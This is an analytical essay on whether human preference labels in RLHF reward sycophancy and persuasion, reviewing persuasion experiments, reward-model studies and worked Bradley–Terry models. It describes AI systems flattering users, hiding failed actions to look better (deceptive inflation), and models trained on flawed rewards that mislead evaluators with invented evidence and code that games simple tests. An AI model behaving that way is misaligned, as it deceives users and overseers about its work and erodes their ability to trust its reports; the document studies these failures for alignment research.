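In other research, approval and belief change moved in the same direction. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, most of them with real money at stake. In one, participants had $3 and decided how much to send to a stranger, knowing that the money sent would double but might get lost on the way. In others, they forecast a company's earnings or decided how much of their money to invest in shares.

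For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a substantial amount or towards sending little or nothing. They then went straight to their decision, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident about their leaning. On average, 77% of the considerations raised by the chatbot with this instruction supported the participant's leaning, compared with 62% for the ordinary chatbot, which was already rather sycophantic.

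Conlon and Schwardmann then measured how far apart people with opposite leanings ended up. The gap between their average choices was 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot, 0.81 after talking to the ordinary one and about 1.00 after talking to the more sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot pulled people on each side away from their initial leaning by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The more sycophantic one had no significant effect in either direction. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected an ordinary chatbot to push people further in the direction they were already leaning.

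Extra sycophancy made the chatbot change participants' beliefs less, and participants also liked it slightly less. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference is only marginally significant.

This is only limited evidence against the idea that whatever changes people's minds must lower approval. The differences in ratings are tiny, around a tenth of those that Naveed and Fain found for their objective version. The outcome was how much money people chose to send, which can change without their coming to believe any particular claim. People may also value usefulness more when a wrong answer costs them money than when they are discussing the four-day week.

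The results are also more compatible with Naveed and Fain's than they look. In both experiments, the ordinary chatbot was already agreeable, and making it more so did not improve its ratings. Approval dropped sharply when Naveed and Fain made the AI less agreeable than usual, which Conlon and Schwardmann did not try. Perhaps people rate a chatbot lower when it stops being agreeable, but no higher once it is agreeable enough. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly suggest that existing models may already be about as validating as users want.

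They think the ordinary chatbot changed minds by mentioning things people had overlooked. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to it reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version reduced errors less but made people more certain that they had chosen well. It thus produced greater certainty but slightly lower approval, whereas both rose in the experiments by Cheng, Rathje and their colleagues.

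### People who moved further and complained less

*Just the Facts* follows up earlier experiments in which conversations with GPT-4 weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Most of its participants firmly believed their theory, and the average belief was 82 out of 100. In the first of its two experiments, belief fell by 10.9 points after the standard conversation.

The researchers then asked everyone whose belief had fallen what they had found persuasive about the AI's comments. Some also criticized the AI, for example for being biased or repetitive. Criticisms appeared in 22% of answers from people whose belief had fallen by 20 points or less, and in 6% of answers from people whose belief had fallen further. The researchers asked people whose belief had not fallen why the AI had failed to persuade them, so that group's criticisms are not comparable.

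Approval and belief change seem to go together here, but the question asked for praise, so the answers include complaints only when people volunteered them. GPT-4o also coded the answers. Some people in the first group may not have been persuaded, since placing the slider slightly differently can lower a rating by a few points. The result also doesn't show whether approval or belief change came first. A person who thinks the AI is biased may discount its arguments, or a person whose belief barely changed may look for faults in the AI to explain why.

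That comparison is also between people who had much the same kind of conversation. Comparing different versions of the AI gives a different result. The researchers told one version to inform people instead of persuading them. Its first message scored 1.4 standard deviations lower on a measure of rapport-building than the standard version's, yet belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as with the standard version. Another version had to persuade without facts or arguments. It built as much rapport as the standard version, but belief fell by only 3.8 points.

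Making the AI much less warm did not detectably reduce its persuasiveness. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so warmth may still have some effect. Rapport describes what the AI wrote, not how participants rated it, so the comparison doesn't show that people liked the purely factual version less.

### Linked across people, separate across conditions

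People who change their beliefs more can also rate the AI higher, even if the version with higher ratings is not the one that changes beliefs more. The first finding is about differences between individuals, while the second is about differences between the versions' averages, as in O'Keefe's objection to persuasiveness ratings.

The trust in AI that people bring to the conversation is one cause of the correlation across people between ratings and belief change. In pooled results from three experiments in *Just the Facts*, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with about 2 more points of belief reduction. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more moved more readily in whichever direction it argued. These people probably also rate AI higher. If so, ratings and belief change would be correlated in every group, even if neither influenced the other.

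For a rating $R$, movement $M$ towards the AI's side, and several conditions, statistics has an exact way to separate these parts. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together, and a correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. The covariance over all participants is

$$\text{Cov}(R, M) = \text{average covariance within conditions} + \text{covariance between condition averages}.$$

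With two conditions of equal size, the last term is a quarter of the product of the two differences in averages:

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,(\bar R_1 - \bar R_2)(\bar M_1 - \bar M_2).$$

In the first conspiracy experiment, the AI arguing for the theory was rated 0.27 points higher on argument strength and moved beliefs 1.5 points more than the AI arguing against it, so the difference between conditions contributes a covariance of 0.27 × 1.5 / 4, or about 0.1. The published figures imply standard deviations of roughly 0.8 for the rating and 20 points for the movement. If ratings and movement correlated at 0.3 within each condition (an invented figure), the covariance within conditions would be 0.3 × 0.8 × 20, or about 4.8.

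The part from differences between people would thus be nearly fifty times as large as the part from the difference between the two AIs. The correlation over all participants would be about 0.30. If the AI arguing against the theory had moved people 1.5 points further instead, the correlation would be about 0.29. A reader could not tell from the correlation alone which AI was more persuasive.

People whose beliefs moved further also changed their mock posts more, with correlations of 0.41 when the AI argued for the theory and 0.34 when it argued against it. But when Claude and Grok argued for the theory, they changed beliefs at least as much as when they argued against it, and changed posts much less. Anyone using belief change to predict which side would affect posts more would have been wrong, despite the correlations.

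A developer, like O'Keefe's campaign designer, chooses the message but not the audience, so the relevant comparison is between versions of the message.

### The results side by side

| Research | Comparison | Approval and related ratings | Belief, attitude or choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, first experiment | AI arguing for a conspiracy theory, compared with one arguing against it | Higher for strength of arguments, new information and collaboration | Similar average movement, but fewer very large changes |
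| Naveed and Fain | Objective AI, compared with the ordinary version | Lower for respect, satisfaction and trust | Opinions changed about as often, but moved towards disagreement with the proposal, and more people lost confidence |
| Cheng and colleagues | Sycophantic AI, compared with one designed to be the opposite | Higher | More confidence in one's own position |
| Rathje and colleagues | Sycophantic AI in political conversations | Higher | More extreme and more certain attitudes |
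| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic AI, compared with the ordinary version | Slightly lower for usefulness and enjoyment | Less movement away from the initial leaning, but more certainty |
| *Just the Facts* | People whose belief fell by more than 20 points, compared with those whose belief fell less | Fewer criticisms | Larger fall, by definition |

The last row compares people, while the others compare versions of the AI, so it neither supports nor contradicts them. In two of the other five rows, approval and conviction both rose with sycophancy. In a third, lower ratings came with less movement. In the remaining two, ratings differed clearly, but average movement or the frequency of change did not. The clearest pattern is that approval tended to rise with the AI's agreement with the user, up to the level of agreement that ordinary chatbots already show. Movement towards the AI's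 side did not follow agreement in the same way.

All of these approval measures come from participants who had just talked to an AI, usually about their own views or decisions. None is a preference label given under a guideline, and following a guideline could change the result. For example, Wang and colleagues' raters score correctness and can use a search engine. A rater who looked up the claims supporting a conspiracy theory would find many of them false and might well prefer the reply that argued against it.

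The order of the questions may also matter. Participants in the conspiracy experiments restated their belief before they rated the AI, and someone who has just raised her confidence by 20 points has a reason to call the arguments strong. People who label preference data normally don't report their beliefs first.

Conlon and Schwardmann came closest to a preference label when they asked participants whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. They acted on the answer for 1% of participants, so the choice could have a real consequence. But participants were choosing between chatbots they had used, or might later use, on different tasks. A rater sees both replies, whereas these participants never saw what the other chatbot would have told them about the decision they had just made.

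## Whether a rater's belief enters the label

The inference from persuasion findings to human feedback has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Text written by an AI can change what its readers believe.
2. What raters believe about the claims in a response affects which response they choose.
3. Therefore, text that changes beliefs earns reward.

There is good evidence for claim 1 and some for claim 2, but claim 3 does not follow from them. Claim 2 concerns what a rater believes when she fills in the form, whether she has believed it since school or only for the last minute.

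### Changing a rater's beliefs

The experiments on smoking bans, conspiracy theories and petitions leave little doubt that AI text can influence ordinary participants, but how much depends heavily on how sure they are beforehand. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), psychology students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it.

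In the first experiment, with 123 students, the last discussion was about a question the student was unsure of (average confidence 21%), and the AI always took the other side. It persuaded 79% of the students, when about 40% might have switched by chance. Their confidence moved 33 points towards the AI's answer, compared with around 10 points in similar studies. In a later experiment, the last question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The AI argued for the wrong answer and still persuaded 42% of those who talked with it. A one-line hint that named the wrong answer without giving reasons persuaded 17%.

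Unlike the psychology students, raters work from a guideline and have more practice, and many of them can look things up. But practice may not protect them much from being persuaded by a wrong answer. When students learned the correct answer after each discussion, an AI that had been wrong in the first four persuaded 61% of them in the fifth, compared with 95% for an AI that had been right every time. When students did not learn the answers, the figures were 89% and 90%. A rater who doesn't look a claim up presumably never finds out whether the reply was right, so she may learn little from thousands of comparisons about when to be suspicious.

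The students who got no feedback had some sense of how accurate the AI was. On a 7-point scale of how often the AI had said something incorrect, they gave 4.0 to the one that had always been wrong in the first four discussions and 3.0 to the one that had always been right. Apparently, a person can notice that an AI is less accurate without becoming harder for it to persuade.

Paying raters for accuracy may not help either. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels suggested by an AI. Those with a more favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. More than half of the annotators skipped the survey about their attitudes to AI, and they left errors uncorrected about as often as the people who liked AI most. Annotators may have left wrong labels in place to save work rather than because they believed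 them, but these results give no reason to think that paid annotators are especially hard to mislead.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was biased against their party. A rater who thinks chatbots are biased against her party may likewise discount political claims in the replies she compares.

The labelling task also differs from most persuasion experiments because the rater reads two replies. If they contradict each other, her credence afterwards depends on both, so a message's effect when read alone overstates its effect in a comparison.

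### Choosing what one believes

Most of the evidence that raters' beliefs affect their labels is indirect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites research by Sap and colleagues in which annotators' beliefs and identities influenced which language they labelled as toxic. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), people picked one of several politically slanted chatbots to check headlines for them. The researchers compare these choices to an earlier finding that people are most likely to select fact-checkers who confirm their attitudes. But the toxicity labels did not concern whether a claim was true, and the people in the headline study picked a chatbot before reading its response.

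*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) addressed the question more directly, using language models of that time. One group of crowdworkers marked whether responses contained any of ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition or refusing a reasonable request. A different group rated the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

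Raters may care less about truth than about getting an answer at all, or they may have missed the errors. Agreement between crowdworkers was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. A factual error could not lower the rating of someone in the second group who overlooked it, even if someone in the first group had noticed it. The small effect therefore doesn't show that raters who think a claim is false ignore that when rating.

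A rater's overall impression of a response can also influence whether they believe its claims. As a check on attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that the model had written to a different prompt. The mismatch doesn't make the response's facts less accurate, and crowdworkers had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request, but they still marked these responses as factually wrong more often. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an early impression of a response and then look for errors in the ones they dislike. If so, belief and approval would be correlated even if belief had no effect on approval.

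The rating form also seems to matter. The crowdworkers who looked for errors before giving an overall rating gave ratings that tracked almost every kind of error more closely than the ratings of people who judged quality alone. So a guideline that has raters score correctness separately, as Wang and colleagues' does, probably makes belief count for more in the label. Belief may not affect the label at all when the response is a limerick, or a speech that a student needs for a debate.

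### A worked model

Suppose reply A asserts a claim C, reply B denies it, and the replies are equally good in every other way. Let *c* be the rater's credence in C after she has read both, so that 1 − *c* is her credence that C is false. The following model is an illustration, not an estimate from data:

$$\text{score of A} - \text{score of B} = 4\,[c - (1 - c)].$$

The Bradley–Terry formula turns this difference into the probability that she chooses A. If she is certain of C, she chooses A 98% of the time, and if her credence is 0.5, she is equally likely to choose either. The number 4 is arbitrary. A smaller positive number would bring every percentage closer to 50 without changing which reply she is more likely to choose.

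Raters are inconsistent, so giving her a probability of choosing the reply she believes is more realistic than assuming she always chooses it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. Someone who picked one of the two replies 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would repeat her choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The 80% is a rough guide, because the calculation treats all pairs as equally hard and leaves out the option to call the replies "about the same".

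Now suppose that B's arguments lower a rater's credence in C by 25 points. The result depends on where she started:

| Credence in C before reading | Credence in C after reading both | A's chance of winning if her credence had not moved | A's actual chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 96% | 77% |
| 0.55 | 0.30 | 60% | 17% |

In the first row, A usually wins even though B changed the rater's belief. She is much less sure of C than she was, but she still thinks it more likely true than false, and A asserts it. In the second row, the same change in belief makes B win. The label depends on how strongly she believes C after reading, and the change in her belief affects the label only through that final level.

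Persuasion still helps B in the first row, where it raises B's chance of winning from 4% to 23%. In both rows it improves B's score relative to A's by 2. So in the model, against the same opponent and with the same raters, a reply does better the more it moves those raters towards its side. This is a weaker conclusion than 3, and it doesn't follow that the more persuasive of two replies wins, or that we can tell from the labels which reply persuaded anyone. A would also win 77% of comparisons if raters' credence had started at 0.65 and not moved, or if A had raised it from 0.40 to 0.65.

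The model assumes that raters give a reply no credit for changing their belief, but some might. A rater who discovers that she was probably too confident about C may be grateful to B for the new information, even if she still leans towards C. If that gratitude were worth 2 points to B in the first row, A's chance would drop from 77% to 31%. Resentment at being contradicted would have the opposite effect. Experiments in which people rated an AI after it had argued with them suggest that both reactions occur, but they can't show how many points either is worth, because participants weren't choosing between two replies.

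### Agreeing with raters or winning them over

A reply can gain approval through a rater's beliefs in two ways. It can state what she already thinks, or it can persuade her that its position is more likely true than false.

A reply can win because raters already agree with it, without persuading them. In the model, a reply that asserts C wins 94% of the time among raters whose credence in C stays at 0.85. Sometimes annotators are also instructed to favor agreement. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) describes a task in which annotators chose the response that a famous person would prefer. The researchers told them to assume that people like responses that support their viewpoints, and not to speculate that the person might want to hear the other side. Labels made under such instructions favor agreement even when the person would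 have chosen differently.

Persuasion changes preference labels most when raters have no firm view. Suppose a topic divides raters, so that 60% have a credence of 0.85 in C and 40% have a credence of 0.15. Without any persuasion, A wins 59% of comparisons. If B lowers everyone's credence by 10 points, A still wins 54%, because hardly anyone has crossed the midpoint. If the raters instead have no idea whether C is true and all start at 0.50, the same 10-point drop reduces A's share from 50% to 31%.

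Many persuasion studies use contested political topics, on which participants already have opinions. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how much persuasion helps a response across preference data as a whole. Much of that data concerns questions such as the cause of a software error or the plot of an unfamiliar novel, where a rater's credence may start near the middle and a modest argument can move it past the midpoint. The same argument also usually moves undecided people further. Wu and colleagues found larger shifts towards the AI, and more changes of side, among participants whose initial beliefs were weak.

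Readers can be persuaded to abandon answers they are confident in, as the students who gave up correct answers were. But those students had first seen the puzzles only minutes earlier, and a long-held political opinion is probably harder to move across the midpoint.

### When style outweighs belief

Replies are rarely equal in everything except one claim. Let *s* be A's advantage in clarity, format and tone, measured in the same units as the score:

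$$\text{score of A} - \text{score of B} = 4\,[c - (1 - c)] + s.$$

Suppose the rater ends with a credence of *c* = 0.30 in C. With belief as the only factor, A scores 1.6 below the other response, and the rater chooses it 17% of the time. If A is much better written, with *s* = 2, it scores 0.4 above the other response and is chosen 60% of the time, although the rater thinks its claim is probably false. In general, A is more likely to be chosen whenever *c* is above 0.5 − *s*/8, which is 0.25 when *s* = 2.

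*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) is an example where belief was roughly equal. Participants read an AI's and a human's annotations of prejudiced language about disability, and agreed with each about equally often when judging sentence by sentence. Asked which annotator they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI, 23.4% chose the human, and the rest had no preference. The researchers plausibly attribute the gap to style and structure, but they did not vary style to test this. Among participants with a preference, 65% chose the AI, which corresponds to an *s* of about 0.6. In the model, an advantage of that size would offset a credence as low as 0.42.

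Style can change what raters believe, although the formula treats the two as separate. In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues had language models answer the same kinds of prompt in different tones by adding hidden instructions, such as to be cautious and uncertain or to be authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked factual errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of the responses themselves.

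| Tone | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, which contained the most. According to Hosking and colleagues, cautious responses were shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' own checks are imperfect and covered only 300 responses for each kind of error, but a few mistakes in them are unlikely to explain a 22-point gap.

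Assertive responses also received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the cause is unclear, since good responses may strike people as more assertive. The people who scored assertiveness were asked "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", so the correlation is partly between approval and perceived persuasiveness.

The error marks measured whether crowdworkers believed, after reading a response, that it was free of factual mistakes. Nobody asked what they had believed about its claims before reading it, so the results show that tone can affect readers' approval and their judgement of accuracy, but they don't show how much a response changed readers' confidence in a claim.

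Later evidence on belief change doesn't match the pattern exactly. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, responses in a plain tone, without hedges or words like "undoubtedly", moved participants 15.6 points towards the AI's side, further than the hesitant or very confident responses did. The plain tone also made participants more likely to change sides than the hesitant tone did. Crowdworkers and raters may thus reward responses that are more assertive than the most persuasive ones. The two experiments used different instructions and material, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

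### What the rater believes the AI did

Belief also matters when a rater judges an AI's actions but can't see all of them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes this case mathematically. For example, a coding assistant may run hundreds of commands while the user sees only a short log, so she has to guess what happened and rate the work based on that guess.

Let *s* now stand for a possible course of events and *G(s)* for how good it really is. When the rater observes *o*, she gives each course of events a probability *B(s | o)*. The value she expects, and the probability that she prefers one attempt to another, are

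$$V(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s), \qquad P(o_1 \text{ over } o_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[V(o_1) - V(o_2)]}},$$

where *β* measures how consistently she chooses the attempt she expects to be better. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with each attempt's real value replaced by the value the rater expects it to have.

The worked model is the special case in which a reply with a true claim is worth 2, one with a false claim is worth −2, and *β* is 1. Reply A has an expected value of 2*c* − 2(1 − *c*), and reply B has the negative of that, so the difference is 4[*c* − (1 − *c*)].

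An AI trained on such choices learns to produce whatever looks good to the rater. Lang and colleagues define two errors in how things look. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent value of a course of events exceeds its real value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. They then define two failures, each by comparison with some other way the AI could behave:

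- *Deceptive inflation*: on average, the AI's work has a larger overestimation error and looks better to the rater.
- *Overjustification*: on average, the AI's work has a smaller underestimation error, but its real value is lower.

Both are easiest to see in the paper's own examples, with invented values added. Suppose an assistant tries to install a program and fails. The failure is worth −5 to the user if the error message is visible and −6 if it is hidden, because she also has to find out what went wrong. Not trying at all is worth 0. When the log is empty, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant failed and hid the message, and a 90% chance that it never tried. The empty log has an expected value of 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6, so with *β* = 1 she prefers it to the visible error message 99% of the time. Hiding errors is deceptive inflation, and her preferences would favor it unless she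 believed that more than 83% of empty logs concealed a failure.

In the other example, the installation succeeds, and the assistant can leave the log empty, as it normally would, or print a long report that the user would rather not read. Success is worth 5 without the report and 4 with it. If the user thinks an empty log means success only half the time and otherwise means the assistant did nothing, she expects a value of 2.5 from it and prefers the report 82% of the time. The report corrects her underestimate but leaves her worse off than if she had trusted the empty log, which is called overjustification.

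Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, and that developers train on her choices as if she had seen everything. They prove that if the behaviour that looks best to her is then not really the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the best behaviour. The problem would disappear if she knew exactly how the AI tends to behave and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. Developers could also try to correct for her beliefs, though they would need to know what she believes. In simulations of the two examples, this correction produced the best behaviour in three of four cases, one of them by luck.

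The theorem supports the idea that training rewards favourable beliefs, but it doesn't cover persuasion by argument. Lang and colleagues assume that an AI can affect what the rater sees only through what happens in the world. This leaves out an AI that tells people how its actions turned out, such as one that manages someone's savings and falsely assures her that they are growing. The beliefs in their account are also about how well the AI did its work, so a rater's confidence in a claim about smoking bans affects the label in the same way only if the rater thinks that saying something true is part of doing the work well.

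### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this kind of training affects people's beliefs about real answers. They used two small language models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming problems. For the questions, the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The researchers trained two versions of it, each with a different reward model, one built from people's judgements of such arguments and the other from preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. For programming, the reward came from passing two very simple tests, which stood in for the checks that people tend to run.

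Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 who judged the passage questions had three minutes for each and a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), far too long to read in that time. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them. All evaluators stated how confident they were that the answer was correct, in steps of 25 from 0% to 100%, and earned more when they were right.

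| Task and source of reward | Increase in answers that evaluators accepted | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. Wen and colleagues counted acceptance of wrong answers only where the model was wrong both before and after training. Since each passage question had two options, both versions of the model must have defended the same wrong answer, and the trained one defended it more convincingly. Its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Training with a reward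 for actual correctness misled people far less, so the flawed rewards are the likely cause.

The figure that Wen and colleagues call "human approval" measures what evaluators believed after reading an answer, not approval in the sense used here. It is the share of answers that evaluators accepted. An evaluator accepted an answer if her confidence in it was above 50%, so the figure records only which side of the midpoint her confidence was on. Evaluators didn't say whether they liked an answer or preferred it to another. They also didn't state their confidence before reading, so we can't tell how far an answer moved them. The comparison between versions does show that the trained model's answers left people with different beliefs than the original model's would have. The size of the difference in confidence is uncertain, partly because the payments discouraged evaluators from answering 50%.

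These evaluators are much closer to raters than most participants in persuasion experiments are, and they fit the case in which persuasion is rewarded most. Someone who has just seen a question about an unfamiliar passage has no existing view that an answer could agree with. If her credence starts near 0.5, a slightly better argument for a wrong answer is enough to make her accept it.

Jones and colleagues found something similar with a much more capable model. On questions where students were unsure, the AI was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth than for a falsehood. In the first discussions, which were about questions the students felt sure about, it persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. The students apparently needed some knowledge of their own, or at least a view to defend, before the truth had any advantage.

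On the passage questions, a model trained on people's preferences left evaluators more inclined to believe wrong answers. We would expect this if belief enters the label, but it would also happen if raters on Chatbot Arena favoured fluent, well-organised replies and fluency made the wrong answers more believable. Wen and colleagues' data cannot separate these explanations, because the preferences and the stated beliefs came from different people.

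## What a reward model learns from preferences and from belief change

A developer can train a reward model to predict which of two replies raters will choose or how far a reply will move its reader's opinion. In both cases, the model's scores come to depend on whatever features of the text help predict the outcome. Researchers can look for those features in the data or in the replies the reward model selects.

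### Agreement and truth in early preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did both for preferences. They took 15,000 random comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 then compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more authoritative, better written, or more consistent with the user's stated beliefs.

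For feature *i*, let $\phi_i$ be 1 if reply A had more of it, −1 if reply B did, and 0 if they were equal. The researchers fitted the formula

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \dots)}},$$

where the weight $\alpha_i$ is what feature *i* contributes to the score. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the score difference split into named parts. On comparisons that the researchers had set aside, it predicted the crowdworkers' choice 71.3% of the time. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, managed about 72%, so a short list of features predicted choices almost as well as a large model with access to the full text.

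No single feature mattered much. The most influential ones raised a reply's chance of winning from 50% to about 56% (a weight of 0.24). A reply that led on four such features would win 72% of the time.

Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the most predictive features in every version of the analysis. It ranked first in only some versions, so the study gives no firm basis for saying that the crowdworkers cared more about agreement than about truth. But agreement and truthfulness each made a reply more likely to win, and the two can conflict. In a hypothetical case where they had equal weights, a reply that endorsed a user's mistake and an otherwise equal reply that corrected it would each win half the time.

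The comparison between agreement and truthfulness is also uneven. The estimate for agreement combines two features, agreement with stated beliefs and with implied ones, because the analysis could not reliably separate their effects. GPT-4 judged which reply was more truthful, so any errors the crowdworkers missed would lower the weight for truthfulness. Many crowdworkers missed errors in Hosking and colleagues' experiments.

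### Replies to 266 misconceptions

To set agreement directly against truth, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They scored replies with the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot from 2023. That reward model had learned helpfulness from human labels and harmlessness from AI labels. Each prompt had

- a bare correction, which told the user the truth without further detail,
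- an explained correction, which also gave reasons, and
- a sycophantic reply, which agreed with the user convincingly.

The sycophantic reply scored higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. The explained correction usually beat the sycophantic reply, but the sycophantic reply still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, which were those Claude 2 rated relatively likely to be true.

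The 95% does not measure how much the reward model favours agreement over truth, because the sycophantic replies gave reasons and the bare corrections did not. The researchers had also selected each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts using another reward model. Adding an explanation to the correction reversed the usual result. The 45% is more informative because both replies then gave reasons, although it too comes from a comparison with unusually polished falsehoods.

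Crowdworkers without internet access also compared the sycophantic replies with the explained corrections, with five people judging each pair. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These crowdworkers were not the users who had stated the misconceptions. When they preferred a false reply, their votes don't show whether they already believed the misconception, were persuaded by the reply or found it better written.

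A reward model's effect on a chatbot depends on which replies are available. In best-of-N sampling, a chatbot writes N replies and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. The researchers instructed a chatbot to be sycophantic and sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, a perfect judge that always preferred truthful replies would have selected a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time, because no truthful one was available. Claude 2's reward model selected a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. So about half the time, a truthful reply was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

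For a chatbot not instructed to be sycophantic, selecting the best of up to 32 replies reduced two kinds of sycophancy: adopting an answer the user suggested, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But Claude 2 became more likely to repeat such mistakes, and to praise work the user said they liked, during its own reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was already present before that stage. Sharma and colleagues therefore conclude that human preferences are part of the cause.

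### Whether the user was right

Agreeing with a user is not a fault when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, sorted preference data by whether the user's claim deserved agreement. An AI grader put each claim into categories such as valid, invalid and contested, then rated each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In one check, the grader matched the majority judgment of three of the researchers on 275 of 299 examples.

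They applied it to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena votes, and Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators from five countries each chose among four replies. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
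| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, from 40% in HH-RLHF to 70% in Community Alignment, neither reply was more agreeable. Among the rest, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The HH-RLHF figure is close to the 56% that Sharma and colleagues estimated for their strongest features, so the newer study mostly refines the older one. Unlike theirs, the newer study does not control for length or quality, so some of the more agreeable replies may have won because they were better.

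Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach chatbots to flatter because they generally like agreement. That conclusion is fair for Community Alignment and mostly fair for HH-RLHF, where the preference for agreement shrinks when a moral claim is invalid. It is harder to accept for Chatbot Arena, where the preference was strongest on invalid moral claims. Arena voters do seem to reward responses that validate someone who describes a quarrel and is in the wrong.

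The people in the three datasets had different roles. Arena voters usually judge replies to their own questions, HH-RLHF crowdworkers chose as if they had written the request, and Community Alignment was designed to study diverse values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these roles may account for part of the contrast. The replies also differ. When both replies are equally agreeable in 70% of pairs, annotators have few chances to show a preference for agreement.

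Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a preference for agreement can mislead a reward model even when the preference is entirely appropriate. Suppose three quarters of users' claims are valid, and raters favour agreement by 14 points on those and disfavour it by 10 points on the rest (invented figures). A reward model that cannot tell valid claims from invalid ones will learn the average preference of 8 points for agreement and apply it to both. It would then favour agreement with invalid claims even though the raters made no mistake. The researchers examined labels and did not train reward models on them, so their study does not show whether real reward models make this error.

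### Other lessons in the labels

Agreement is one feature among many, and datasets disagree about most of them. Movva and colleagues estimated how much each of the features they discovered changes a reply's chance of winning, holding length constant:

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
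| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Frames things optimistically and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Reddit votes | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

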